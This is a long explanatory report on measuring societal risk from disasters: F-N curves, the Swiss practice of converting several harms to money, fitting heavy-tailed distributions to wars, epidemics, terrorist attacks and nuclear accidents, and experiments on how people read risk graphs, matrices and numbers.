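The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that the number of deaths, N, is a poor guide to an accident's effect on society. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, they drew on several empirical studies and concluded that there was too little justification for using any function of N to measure that effect. One reason was that people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. Their objection applies to the disutility function that Evans and Verlander recommend as much as to a criterion line, because both depend only on N.

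People may learn a great deal from an accident that kills nobody if it shows that experts had misjudged a technology, but they learn little about the safety of buses from a crash that kills 40 passengers. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its other reactors for a time, and Germany decided to close its own. The Japanese cost estimate excludes the fuel that power companies burned to replace nuclear power.

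The usual view is that a measure used in regulation has to be checkable. Two analysts should be able to calculate it in the same way, and after an accident somebody should be able to compare the prediction with what happened. Britain's *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the European Commission* (2015), for example, include outcomes that an inspector could establish within days. An accident qualifies for notification if it kills one person, puts six people on the site in hospital for at least a day, or leaves one home outside the site damaged and unusable.

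Public alarm is much harder to predict because it depends on news coverage, other recent accidents and whether people trust the regulator. A company might also reduce it with a publicity campaign, without improving safety. These are strong reasons not to include alarm in a legal limit, but a government can still consider it when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Later cancers have a similar problem, since doctors usually cannot tell which cases the radiation caused.

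### Several harms on one scale

In 1986 a chemical warehouse burned at Schweizerhalle, near Basel. Nobody died, but the water used to fight the fire washed pesticides into the Rhine, killing fish far downstream. Switzerland then wrote the *Ordinance on Protection against Major Accidents*, which requires owners of hazardous sites to estimate possible harm to the environment as well as the public. The Federal Office for the Environment's *Major accident prevention* lists deaths, injuries and serious damage to surface water and groundwater among the possible consequences.

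The enforcement authority then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under Article 7 of the *Ordinance of 27 February 1991 on Protection against Major Accidents* (1991), an accident must be less likely the more the need for protection outweighs the interests in running the site. The article gives no formula, so the environment office's guidance carries great weight, according to Omnilex, a legal research service. The guidance converts each kind of harm into a score between 0 and 1, so an authority can judge polluted groundwater on the same diagram as deaths. Setting those scores requires someone to decide how much polluted groundwater is as bad as a given number of deaths.

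When the Danish EPA compared European practice in 2009, the countries with numerical risk criteria had none for environmental damage, and the NRC has repeatedly declined to set a goal for contaminated land. The Danish review suggested using the European rules on which accidents to report to match environmental damage with human harm. Its category for deaths on the site and injuries outside it also includes lasting damage to half a hectare of protected habitat or ten kilometres of river. The next category up covers deaths outside the site, and its environmental thresholds are three times as high. These pairings are easy to apply, but officials chose the original thresholds to decide which accidents to report, so they are a weak basis for treating the harms as equally bad.

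Switzerland's national risk analysis, which is separate from the accident ordinance, converts 12 kinds of harm into money. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) bases the prices roughly on what society would pay to avoid one more unit of each harm. The prices imply these equivalents:

| Harm | Price in francs | Amount equal to one death |
|---|---|---|
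| One death | 7.4 million | 1 |
| One life-threatening injury or illness | 500,000 | About 15 |
| One square kilometre of damaged ecosystem for a year | 330,000 | About 22 |
| One person without an essential supply for a day | 500 | 14,800 |
| One person needing assistance for a day | 250 | 29,600 |

The method assumes that each unit counts the same however many there are, so it treats housing one person for 81 years as equally bad as housing 29,600 people for a day. It also assumes that the harms can be added together.

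The result can depend on how the analyst classifies a harm. The office typically counts one day of assistance for each person evacuated. For Fukushima's 165,000 displaced people, that would come to 41 million francs, less than the value assigned to six deaths. If officials had to house them all for a year, the figure would be 15 billion francs, equivalent to about 2,000 deaths. People who stay with friends or relatives do not count towards accommodation.

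The office also tries to include some of the effects that concerned Slovic and his colleagues. It grades loss of public confidence in government from a few days of highly critical news coverage to lasting damage in which residents might form vigilante groups. It assigns each grade the average cost of the matching class of financial loss. The worst grade is therefore in the same class as an event that kills more than 10,000 people, and the mildest is in the same class as one that kills up to ten, although few people would say that a few days of critical coverage are as serious as several deaths.

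The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) describes a nuclear accident that would contaminate 2,600 square kilometres and mainly damage the economy and public services. Pandemics and armed conflict could also do severe economic damage, but they could kill large numbers of people too. An axis of deaths alone would leave out most of the harm from the nuclear accident. The office prices 12 kinds of harm and adds them into a total. It acknowledges that its prices may have a crucial effect on the total, and that there is no scientific basis for the weights it gives to different supplies. It also publishes a profile of all 12 harms for each hazard, so readers can see what the total contains.

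### Two hazards that change places

Suppose a chlorine leak and a reactor accident each have a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year. The leak kills 100 people and forces 2,000 others to leave home for a day. The reactor accident causes no early deaths, but officials have to house 50,000 people for a year, and 500 square kilometres of land stay damaged for ten years. Another four million people each receive a dose of one millisievert.

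| Measure | Chlorine leak | Reactor accident | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | 100 | 0 | Chlorine leak |
| All deaths, if small doses count | 100 | 200 | Reactor accident |
| People displaced for more than a month | 0 | 50,000 | Reactor accident |
| Cost at Swiss prices, without later cancers | 0.74 billion francs | 6.2 billion francs | Reactor accident |

The cost of the reactor accident is

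50,000 × 365 × 250 + 500 × 10 × 330,000 ≈ 6.2 billion francs

If the residents could go home after 30 days and the land recovered within a year, the cost would fall to 540 million francs, and the chlorine leak would be worse on that measure too.

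## Can the curve be fitted to past disasters when the tail is heavy?

After choosing a measure of harm, an analyst needs to know how often each amount of harm occurs. For wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks, this information usually comes from historical records. The records give a reasonable picture of moderately large disasters, but many of these hazards have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events cause much or most of the total harm. The most important part of the curve must then be estimated from few or no recorded events.

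### From a list of disasters to a curve

To draw an F-N curve from a record of past disasters, the analyst ranks the events by deaths, worst first, and divides each event's rank by the number of years the record covers. WASH-1400 did this for hurricanes.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 wars and other mass killings since the first century. They calculated the average gap between events above each size, which is roughly 1/F:

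| Deaths | Average gap, using recorded deaths | Average gap, using deaths rescaled to the 2015 population |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 or more | 24 years | 10 years |
| 5 million or more | 93 years | 35 years |
| 50 million or more | 346 years | 104 years |

Rescaling greatly raises the death tolls of early wars because the world had far fewer people then. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people out of a world population of about 240 million. The same share of 7.2 billion would be about 390 million, above the rescaled figure of 230 million for the Second World War. Rescaling is useful for estimating what share of humanity a war might kill, but it assumes that death tolls grow in proportion to population. The figure of 13 million is also doubtful. Historians inferred it from a fall in the tax census, which may partly reflect a loss of tax collectors, and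 Cirillo and Taleb think it could be ten times too high.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as one event. Historians group many separate campaigns of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries under the name "Mongol invasions". Counting each campaign as its own event moves deaths from the far right of the diagram towards the middle. Cirillo and Taleb considered splitting any conflict longer than 25 years, but acknowledged that the cut-off was arbitrary.

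Small events often go unrecorded, especially in earlier centuries, which makes the left side of the curve too flat. Cirillo and Taleb therefore left out conflicts with fewer than 3,000 deaths. The number of people or machines at risk also changes over time, so for nuclear accidents, analysts usually divide the number of accidents by the number of reactors running each year.

### How the slope determines the average

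Suppose that above some size the curve follows

F(N) = F(1) / Nᵃ

This is the formula for a criterion line, but here a describes how disasters actually occur. The expected deaths per year from events that kill between A and B people are

∫ N × a F(1) N⁻ᵃ⁻¹ dN, taken from A to B

Each tenfold band of deaths therefore contributes 10¹⁻ᵃ times as much as the band below it. With one fatal event a year, the expected deaths are:

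| Deaths in one event | a = 0.6 | a = 1 | a = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 to 100 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 0.84 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 14 | 2.3 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 36 | 2.3 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 90 | 2.3 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 227 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Total | 375 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

With a = 0.6, events that kill more than 100,000 people happen once in 1,000 years but cause 60% of the deaths. A record of a century or two would probably contain none of them, and its average death toll would then be far too low. With a = 1.4, the same events add very little to the average.

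The average also depends on where the curve stops. If the largest possible event kills ten million people instead of one million, the average for a = 0.6 rises from 375 to 945 deaths a year, while the average for a = 1.4 stays at 3.5. With no upper limit, the average is infinite whenever a is 1 or less. No disaster can kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite, but for a below 1 it depends mainly on an assumption about the largest events.

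A low value of a can also cause a hazard to fail a criterion line. A curve with a = 0.6 falls more slowly than a line with a slope of −1, so it must eventually cross that line, however low it starts, unless there is a limit to how large an accident can be.

### Fitting the slope

On logarithmic axes this formula gives a straight line, so many researchers have fitted a line through the points and read off its slope. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warned that such graphical fits can be "grossly erroneous". Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, measured the error by generating 10,000 values from a distribution with a = 1.5 (they quote exponents for the probability density, which are higher by 1). Lines fitted to histograms of these values gave estimates of a between about 0.2 and 0.5, from which an analyst would have concluded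 that the average was infinite when it was finite. Lines fitted to the cumulative curve gave much better estimates, from 1.37 to 1.57, but their stated margins of error were still too small.

A straight-looking plot is also weak evidence that the formula above, a power law, applies. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential and a log-normal distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The F-N curve of a log-normal distribution can look straight over a wide range but gradually steepens, and the distribution's average is always finite.

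Their alternative starts with maximum likelihood, which finds the value of a that makes the recorded death tolls most probable. For n events at or above a threshold m, with tolls x₁, x₂ and so on, the estimate is

a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / m)

and its standard error is about a/√n. Suppose five accidents killed 10, 20, 40, 100 and 1,000 people, and the threshold is 10. The logarithms add up to 9.0, so a is 0.56, with a standard error of 0.25. Without the largest accident, a would be 0.91. Clauset and colleagues recommend having at least 50 events.

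To set the threshold, the analyst tries many values and keeps the one that minimises the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves. The analyst then tests whether a power law is plausible by simulating thousands of data sets from the fitted curve, fitting a power law to each, and counting how many deviate from their own fit by more than the real data deviate from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if 10% or fewer do. If the power law is not rejected, the analyst compares it with rivals such as the log-normal by calculating which makes the data more probable and whether the difference could be due to chance.

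They applied this procedure to 24 data sets that researchers had suspected of following power laws. Seven failed the plausibility test. Only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, fitted a power law well and ruled out all the rival distributions. Wars from 1816 to 1980 gave a = 0.7 and terrorist attacks gave a = 1.4, but both could equally have been log-normal.

### Terrorist attacks and wars

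The record of terrorist attacks is unusually large. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to estimate how likely it was that at least one attack in those forty years would kill 2,749 people or more, the recorded toll in New York on 11 September 2001. They removed that attack from the data, after which the largest toll was about 500, and fitted several curves to attacks with ten or more deaths.

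A power law gave a probability of 30%, or 35% with a varying threshold. Another heavy-tailed curve, the stretched exponential, gave 19%, and the log-normal gave 11%. The data could not rule out any of these curves. All the estimates were well above 1%, which is good evidence that the attack was not a freak event. But even with data on thousands of attacks, the choice of curve changes the estimate by a factor of about three.

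Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended even more on the number of attacks. The chance of another attack on that scale was 4% to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000. The shape of the tail does not determine how many attacks to expect.

For wars, Cirillo and Taleb estimated the tail exponent a at about 0.67 from recorded deaths and 0.63 from rescaled deaths. Both values imply an infinite average unless the curve has an upper limit. They therefore stretched the scale of deaths so that the world's population lay at infinity, fitted a power law on the stretched scale and converted the result back. Among conflicts with at least 145,000 rescaled deaths, the recorded average was 17.7 million and their corrected average was 36.9 million.

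The estimate of *a* is robust to bad data. Fewer than 0.5% of 100,000 resamples of the wars gave a value of 1 or more. The corrected average is less reliable because it also depends on the tail between the worst war on record and one that kills everyone on Earth.

### Epidemics and a disputed average

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death, with an estimated 137.5 million deaths, accounts for about 39% of all deaths in the data. They estimated a at 0.62, using only the epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, of which there were about 25. Two standard errors either side of their result give a range for a from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the fit does not establish whether a is below 1.

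Corral (2020) reanalysed the data in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* and points out that a true power law should give the same value of a at any sufficiently high threshold. In these data, the value of a increased with the threshold. A log-normal curve fitted all 72 epidemics, and simulated log-normal data showed the same increase. The power law fitted about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics. The evidence that the average is infinite, or even apparently infinite, is therefore weak.

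A second reply, Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, accepts the power law for the sake of argument and asks what the average would be. All the modelled figures below use a = 0.62 and differ only in how the curve ends:

| Assumption about the largest epidemics | Average deaths in epidemics that kill more than 200,000 |
|---|---|
| None (average of the recorded epidemics) | 14.0 million |
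| Frequencies drop off exponentially at around 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| Frequencies drop off exponentially at around 4 billion deaths | 12.5 million |
| Power law stops at the world's population | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's stretched scale | 26.5 million |
| Power law, with anything beyond the world's population counted as killing everyone | 29.9 million |

The last assumption gives each large epidemic about a one-in-700 chance of killing all eight billion people, which adds about 11 million deaths to the average. Cirillo and Taleb's method similarly concentrates probability close to total extinction. Corral sees no physical reason for this.

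Most of these curves are nearly identical up to about a billion deaths. A record of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large, so the data cannot show which curve is right. Corral concludes that calculating the average is pointless and that analysts should use other measures of risk. Cirillo and Taleb also distrust simple averages, but think a corrected average is worth having. The modelled averages in Corral's table differ by a factor of 11, which is strong evidence against using the corrected average as a single risk number.

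Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided an upper limit by measuring intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of world population. Their 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 gave a = 0.71. They kept this curve fixed but let the number of epidemics vary, since it had changed ninefold over the period. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza occurred every 91 years on average at the rate of that time, and would occur every 400 years at the current rate. If new diseases emerged three times as often as now, the average interval would fall to 127 years.

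Marani and colleagues give a 95% range of 332 to 489 years for the current interval. That range allows for errors of up to 50% in the historical figures, but not for the choice of curve. They had death tolls for only 182 of the epidemics and assumed that 105 others with no known toll were small. They also left out epidemics after 1945 so that modern treatments would not distort the curve. As a result, the curve is a poor guide to how many people an epidemic would kill today.

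In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues (2021) extended the estimate to pandemics that kill most of humanity, and put the average interval between them at less than 12,000 years. No pandemic in the four centuries of records was close to that severe, so this figure depends entirely on the fitted curve holding far beyond the data.

### Nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and measured their cost in dollars, counting each death as $6 million. The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million fell after the 1970s, to between 0.002 and 0.003 per reactor per year. Their median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail became heavier, with a tail exponent *a* between 0.5 and 0.6, and Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage.

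*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) calculates that a 60% share for the largest event would correspond to a = 0.4 under a pure power law. It concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are "dragon kings", events too large to belong to the same distribution as the rest, perhaps because releases above a certain size run out of control. If so, even a well-fitted curve would underestimate the worst accidents. But the test relies on few events, and the largest costs are uncertain, as when Japan's estimate for Fukushima doubled in ten years.

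In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within fifty years. Some nuclear experts reject such forecasts, arguing that past rates don't apply to future plants because the industry modifies its reactors after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty with every kind of client and still find stable patterns. Their data partly support both sides, because the accident rate changed but the distribution of costs was much the same in the 1980s as in 1990–2014.

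The database relies on English-language reports and records losses across the whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, fuel factories and transport. An F-N curve for deaths from reactor accidents could therefore look very different.

### What years without a disaster can show

For the worst disasters, the record often contains no events at all. If an event happens independently at a steady rate r, the chance of none in T years is e⁻ʳᵀ. This falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so an empty record gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of

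r = 3 / T

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and no accident has caused 100 or more early deaths. The upper bound is therefore 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which for 400 reactors would mean one such accident every 17 years. WASH-1400 estimated a frequency of about 10⁻⁷ for the same toll. The record is consistent with that estimate, but also with a rate 1,500 times higher. Bringing the bound down to 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident, or 75,000 years with 400 reactors. Bringing it down to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per plant-year, the lowest frequency in the American target for advanced reactors, would take six million plant-years.

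The bound also assumes that conditions stay the same. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) points out that a forecaster in 1864 who relied only on history would have expected no American president to be killed in office over the next forty years, but three were. By 1864 the country had gone 75 years without an assassination, so the upper bound was 3/75, or 0.04 a year. That allows for 1.6 assassinations in forty years, which is a better warning than zero but still too low.

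The same reasoning applies to the claim that the world has become more peaceful since 1945. If wars that kill at least five million people occur once every 93 years on average, the chance of sixty years without one is about 52%. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo writes that a few decades of relative peace therefore mean nothing statistically. But according to the 2015 study, the data neither support nor contradict a structural change in violence.

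### Records and models

When there are few recorded accidents, analysts build the curve from a model. In its comparisons of energy sources, the Paul Scherrer Institute uses accident records for coal, oil and gas but probabilistic risk assessments for nuclear plants. A curve based on records still includes accidents caused by faults that engineers have since fixed. A model can describe a plant as it is today but, like WASH-1400's fault trees, leaves out any cause the analysts did not list.

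Wheatley and colleagues say that almost all studies of past accidents have found that probabilistic risk assessments greatly underestimate the danger. Specialists in these assessments reply that many of the assessments cover only faults inside the plant during normal operation, so their results should not be compared with a record of accidents from every cause. This is a fair defence, but it also means that a curve from such an assessment shows only part of the risk.

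The two approaches can be checked against each other where accidents are frequent enough to count. WASH-1400 estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which implies about one in the world's experience so far. There have been three at large power plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. This is mild evidence that the estimate was too low for core melts in general, although WASH-1400 did not cover reactors of Chernobyl's type. The count provides little evidence about the right-hand end of the curve, where the consequences are largest.

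Pandemic models have the same limit. *Global health 2050* draws on a model that uses historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics. The simulations can combine levels of contagiousness and deadliness that have never occurred together, but someone has to decide how likely each combination is. *Pandemic risk* calculates expected losses from a similar curve and divides influenza pandemics into moderate and severe. Its example of a severe pandemic is the 1918 pandemic, so the high-loss end of the modelled curve relies on the same event that dominates the modern record.

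## Do people read these curves correctly, and when does one number serve better?

Analysts can fit very different curves to the same disasters, so a single curve looks more certain than it is. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) defined risk as the whole set of scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences, which leads to a cumulative curve like the one for the imaginary dam. They recommended drawing a family of these curves instead of one.

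Kaplan and Garrick thought that a single number was "not a big enough concept" for risk, and that even one curve was not enough when the frequencies are uncertain. Analysts still use their definition of risk, including Paté-Cornell (2025) in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*.

### How to read a family of curves

The reader uses the 90% curve in such a family by picking a number of deaths, going up to the curve and reading off the frequency. The analyst is 90% confident that accidents that kill at least that many people are no more frequent than that frequency.

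Suppose that at 100 deaths the 10%, 50% and 90% curves give frequencies of 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ a year. If the logarithms of the possible frequencies follow a bell curve, the average frequency is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, five times the median. A plant with a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year would therefore meet it if judged by the median but exceed it if judged by the average.

The analyst works out the confidence level separately at each number of deaths, so the 90% doesn't apply to the curve as a whole. The true curve could be above the 90% curve at 10 deaths and below it at 1,000. The 90% also doesn't mean that an accident has a 90% chance of happening.

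Kaplan and Garrick also wanted analysts to include a category for scenarios nobody has thought of. The analyst can estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet, as for any other event that has never occurred. But the analyst still has to guess how many people such an accident would kill, and Kaplan and Garrick give no method for that.

They accepted that an analyst could weight the outcomes and average them into one number, but thought this lost a great deal of information. They preferred to show a decision maker the families of curves for two designs and ask whether the safer one was worth its extra cost. They said their definitions had reduced confusion in courtrooms and elsewhere, but did not test whether people could read the diagrams.

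### Probabilities are easier to read than averages

Few people have tested this since. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* lists only two experiments on how people understand probability distributions. For one of them, *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people* (1987), Ibrekk and Morgan showed well-educated people nine displays of an uncertain quantity, including an error bar, a pie chart, a density curve (which peaks at the most likely value) and a cumulative curve.

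People using the cumulative curve estimated the chance of exceeding a given value very well, but some were badly wrong about the average. People using density curves tended to pick the peak as the average. Engineers performed similarly, and half-remembered statistics did not help.

This is encouraging for F-N curves, which answer questions about exceeding a value, such as "how often do accidents kill 100 or more people?" But readers should not have to estimate expected deaths from the curve. Ibrekk and Morgan recommended placing a cumulative curve directly above a density curve and marking the average on both. The same food safety agency's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* recommends a similar pair, in which the cumulative curve falls from left to right like an F-N curve.

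Fygenson and Padilla, in *Impact of Vertical Scaling on Normal Probability Density Function Plots*, ran experiments with 600 and 401 people and found that drawing density curves at different vertical scales can also lead readers to misjudge the probabilities. Users in early trials for *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* found histograms more intuitive than density curves.

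### Logarithmic axes

F-N curves also usually have two logarithmic axes, which even scientists have trouble reading. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which professional ecologists answered 93% of questions about ordinary graphs correctly, but only 56% of questions about graphs with two logarithmic axes. It also cites a study in which engineering students had particular difficulty with negative exponents such as 10⁻⁴, which most F-N diagrams use to label frequency.

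The pandemic prompted larger experiments. In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 Americans a graph of COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Their regression results imply these success rates:

| Task | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Say in which of two periods COVID-19 deaths rose more | 84% | 41% |
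| Answer a similar question about an invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Forecast deaths a week ahead within a statistical model's 95% range | 41% | 30% |

Presumably most people in the logarithmic group judged the increase by the steepness of the line. Readers of an F-N diagram could make a similar mistake by treating equal distances as equal reductions in risk. Lowering a frequency from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ a year prevents 90 accidents in a million years, while lowering it by the same distance again, to 10⁻⁶, prevents only nine more.

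Romano and colleagues also report that the scale changed people's policy preferences, but this evidence is weak. The differences appear only after they adjust for other answers, including those to the comprehension questions, which the scale had also affected. A direct comparison of the two groups shows no clear difference in support for closing businesses, preferred reopening date, willingness to wear masks or support for a mask tax.

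That agrees with *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 2,500 Canadians. Support for confinement was much the same whether people saw a linear graph, a logarithmic one or none, though 54% of them already gave it the highest possible score. In Britain, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues showed about 900 people a 12% risk of death on a linear or a logarithmic ladder (*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, 2021). The scale made no significant difference to how high they thought the risk was or how well they felt they understood it, but feeling that one understands a graph is weak evidence of reading it correctly.

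Logarithmic scales do help with some tasks. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that logarithmic scales made rapid growth easier to anticipate, because people could extend a straight line. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, an experiment with Lithuanian participants, found that a linear scale was better for describing a graph and a logarithmic one for predicting growth. F-N curves don't show growth over time, so this advantage matters little for them.

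### Dutch officials and maps

There is less evidence on F-N curves themselves. According to *Groepsrisico op de kaart gezet* (Gooijer, Wiersma and colleagues, 2007), two Dutch advisory councils concluded that officials found group risk hard to work with and many people found it hard to understand. One reason was that it is neither a single number nor a contour on a map.

Gooijer and colleagues therefore developed two maps, each divided into squares of, for example, 100 by 100 metres. For the first, they calculated an F-N curve for the accidents that could reach each square, then coloured the square by how close its curve came to the Dutch criterion line or how far it exceeded it. The colours on the second map showed how many of the expected deaths would occur in each square. They tried the maps in workshops about railway transport through Dordrecht and the Chemelot chemical site, and concluded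 that people who were not risk analysts learned more from a map than from a curve.

The workshops were not a controlled test, and the researchers were judging their own maps. Participants objected that red suggested a ban and green suggested safety, neither of which was true, though some found the colours intuitive. The maps also reduce each square's curve to a single number. The first map uses the ratio used to decide whether a plant passes a criterion line, so it has the same faults as that ratio, and the second uses expected deaths. Gooijer and colleagues recommended using both maps alongside the F-N curve.

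### Comparisons with other risks

WASH-1400 printed its reactor curve beside curves for other hazards to make it meaningful to readers. In a 1988 manual for chemical plant managers, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic ranked such comparisons by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. They put comparisons with the same risk at another time near the top and comparisons with unrelated risks at the bottom. When Emilie Roth and colleagues asked people to judge 14 comparisons in 1990, the answers did not match the ranking.

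Later work partly supports the manual. Freeman and colleagues found that people considered comparisons with other dangers less helpful than descriptions of people at higher or lower risk from the same disease. *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998) reports that comparisons with normal background levels raised concern when a risk was high and lowered it when a risk was low. Outrage raised concern overall but did not cancel this effect.

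People can also give descriptions more weight than numbers. In one of Freeman and colleagues' experiments, people rated a 0.1% risk of death for an 85-year-old man with two health conditions as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old man.

### What a single number does well and badly

A single number can trigger a decision without further argument. For example, if core damage frequency rises above 10⁻⁴ a year, the operator has to act. Managers can track the number from year to year, and an auditor can repeat the calculation, although repeating it can't show that the estimate is right.

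People are less likely to misread one number than a curve, but the number's format affects how large the risk seems. Freeman and colleagues asked people to rate risks from 0 (very low) to 100 (very high). For risks between 1% and 20%, people who saw "1 in x" rated them about 30 points higher than people who saw a percentage.

The number also doesn't measure how often the most severe accidents happen, and managers may improve it without making anyone safer. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, and one such accident in ten leads to a large release. One upgrade would prevent half of all core damage accidents, but all of these would have been contained anyway. Another would prevent nine in ten large releases without preventing any core damage. A manager judged on core damage frequency would choose the first, which wouldn't reduce the frequency of large releases.

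A single number also looks more certain than the estimate behind it. Adding a range helps, but it can damage trust. *Presenting uncertainty in health risk assessment* (1995) describes three studies, each with 180 to 272 people, in which some participants took an agency's discussion of uncertainty as a sign of honesty and others took it as a sign of incompetence. People also seemed to find an estimate of 10⁻⁶ less credible than one of 10⁻³. This is a problem for F-N curves too, which mostly show such low frequencies.

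### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of impact on the other. Governments use risk matrices in national risk registers, and companies use them to decide which hazards to deal with first. The British register, for example, has had five likelihood bands, each covering probabilities about five times higher than those in the band below.

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that a risk matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. Suppose hazard A has a 0.9% chance of occurring and would kill 190 people, while hazard B has a 1.1% chance and would kill 45. If one impact band runs from 41 to 200 deaths and a likelihood band ends at 1%, both hazards get the same impact rating but B gets a higher likelihood rating, even though A's expected deaths are 1.7 and B's are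 0.5.

Cox also showed that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when likelihood falls as severity rises, which is the usual pattern for accidents. Like an f-N plot, a matrix treats each entry separately, so dividing a hazard with a 6% likelihood into ten scenarios of 0.6% each would move it down two bands on the British scale.

Sutherland and colleagues tested whether people understand matrices. In their first experiment, 1,426 British people answered 18 questions comparing flood risks. Those who used a standard matrix got an average of 7.6 right, not significantly more than the 7.2 for those who read a short paragraph.

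In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, the labels on the scale affected scores far more than the picture did. People who saw the levels labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 got 10.4 questions right on average, compared with 7.6 for those who saw 1 to 5, although the researchers had told both groups that each level was five times the last. With the 1-to-625 labels and a separate key, people who read the paragraph did about as well as those who saw the matrix. The effect of the labels suggests labelling the axes of an F-N diagram with ordinary numbers instead of exponents.

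### A few frequencies in words

Another compromise is to state a few points from the curve, such as "a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 or more people". The probability has to be given as a number, because people interpret verbal phrases differently. When Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019) asked 881 people what 29 phrases meant as numbers, the answers varied widely (*Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*). *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes the alarm in 2015 when the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified processed meat as a cause of cancer. People were alarmed because they were not clearly told that the classification doesn't measure how much processed meat raises the risk.

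Sutherland and colleagues warn that more people misjudge which of two risks is larger when the risks are written as "1 in x" and x differs, so "1 in 10,000" is not the best wording. Keeping x fixed avoids the problem. For the imaginary dam, an engineer could write: "In a million years of operation, about 410 failures would kill 15 or more people, 56 would kill 100 or more, and 14 would kill 225." This wording also makes it easy to tell apart plants A and B, which have the same expected deaths. In a million years, A would have 10,000 accidents that each kill one person, and B would have one accident that kills 10,000.

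An analyst could instead report the average and one number for the tail. The dam's failures kill 49 people on average, but the worst tenth of them kill an average of 160. This works less well for hazards with a heavy tail, where the average of the worst events depends on disasters nobody has recorded. The frequency of accidents above a fixed size is more reliable for these hazards because it does not depend on where the curve ends, but it does not show how far accidents exceed that size.

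*The decision uncertainty toolkit*, designed for public health crises, combines numerical measures of risk with graphs. On one graph, a vertical line marks a limit such as hospital capacity, and shading shows the probability of exceeding it.

### Matching the display to the task

The experiments mostly tested members of the public on individual or invented risks, so they are only indirect evidence about officials dealing with rare disasters.

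| Task | Most suitable display | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding how often accidents exceed a given size | F-N curve with ordinary numbers on its axes and expected deaths printed beside it | Experiments on cumulative curves and scale labels |
| Comparing two designs when the estimates are uncertain | Families of curves side by side | Kaplan and Garrick's argument, without a test |
| Deciding where to allow new housing | Maps, with the F-N curve as a supplement | Workshops run by the maps' designers |
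| Tracking one plant and triggering a review | A point metric, with a second one for large releases or deaths | Regulators' experience |
| Telling residents about possible disasters | Two or three frequencies in words, all for the same number of years | Experiments on number formats |
| Ranking a long list of hazards | The estimates themselves, or a matrix whose labels show the true ratios | Two randomised experiments and Cox's analysis |

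## What do AI developers and lawmakers use now, and is any of it a curve?

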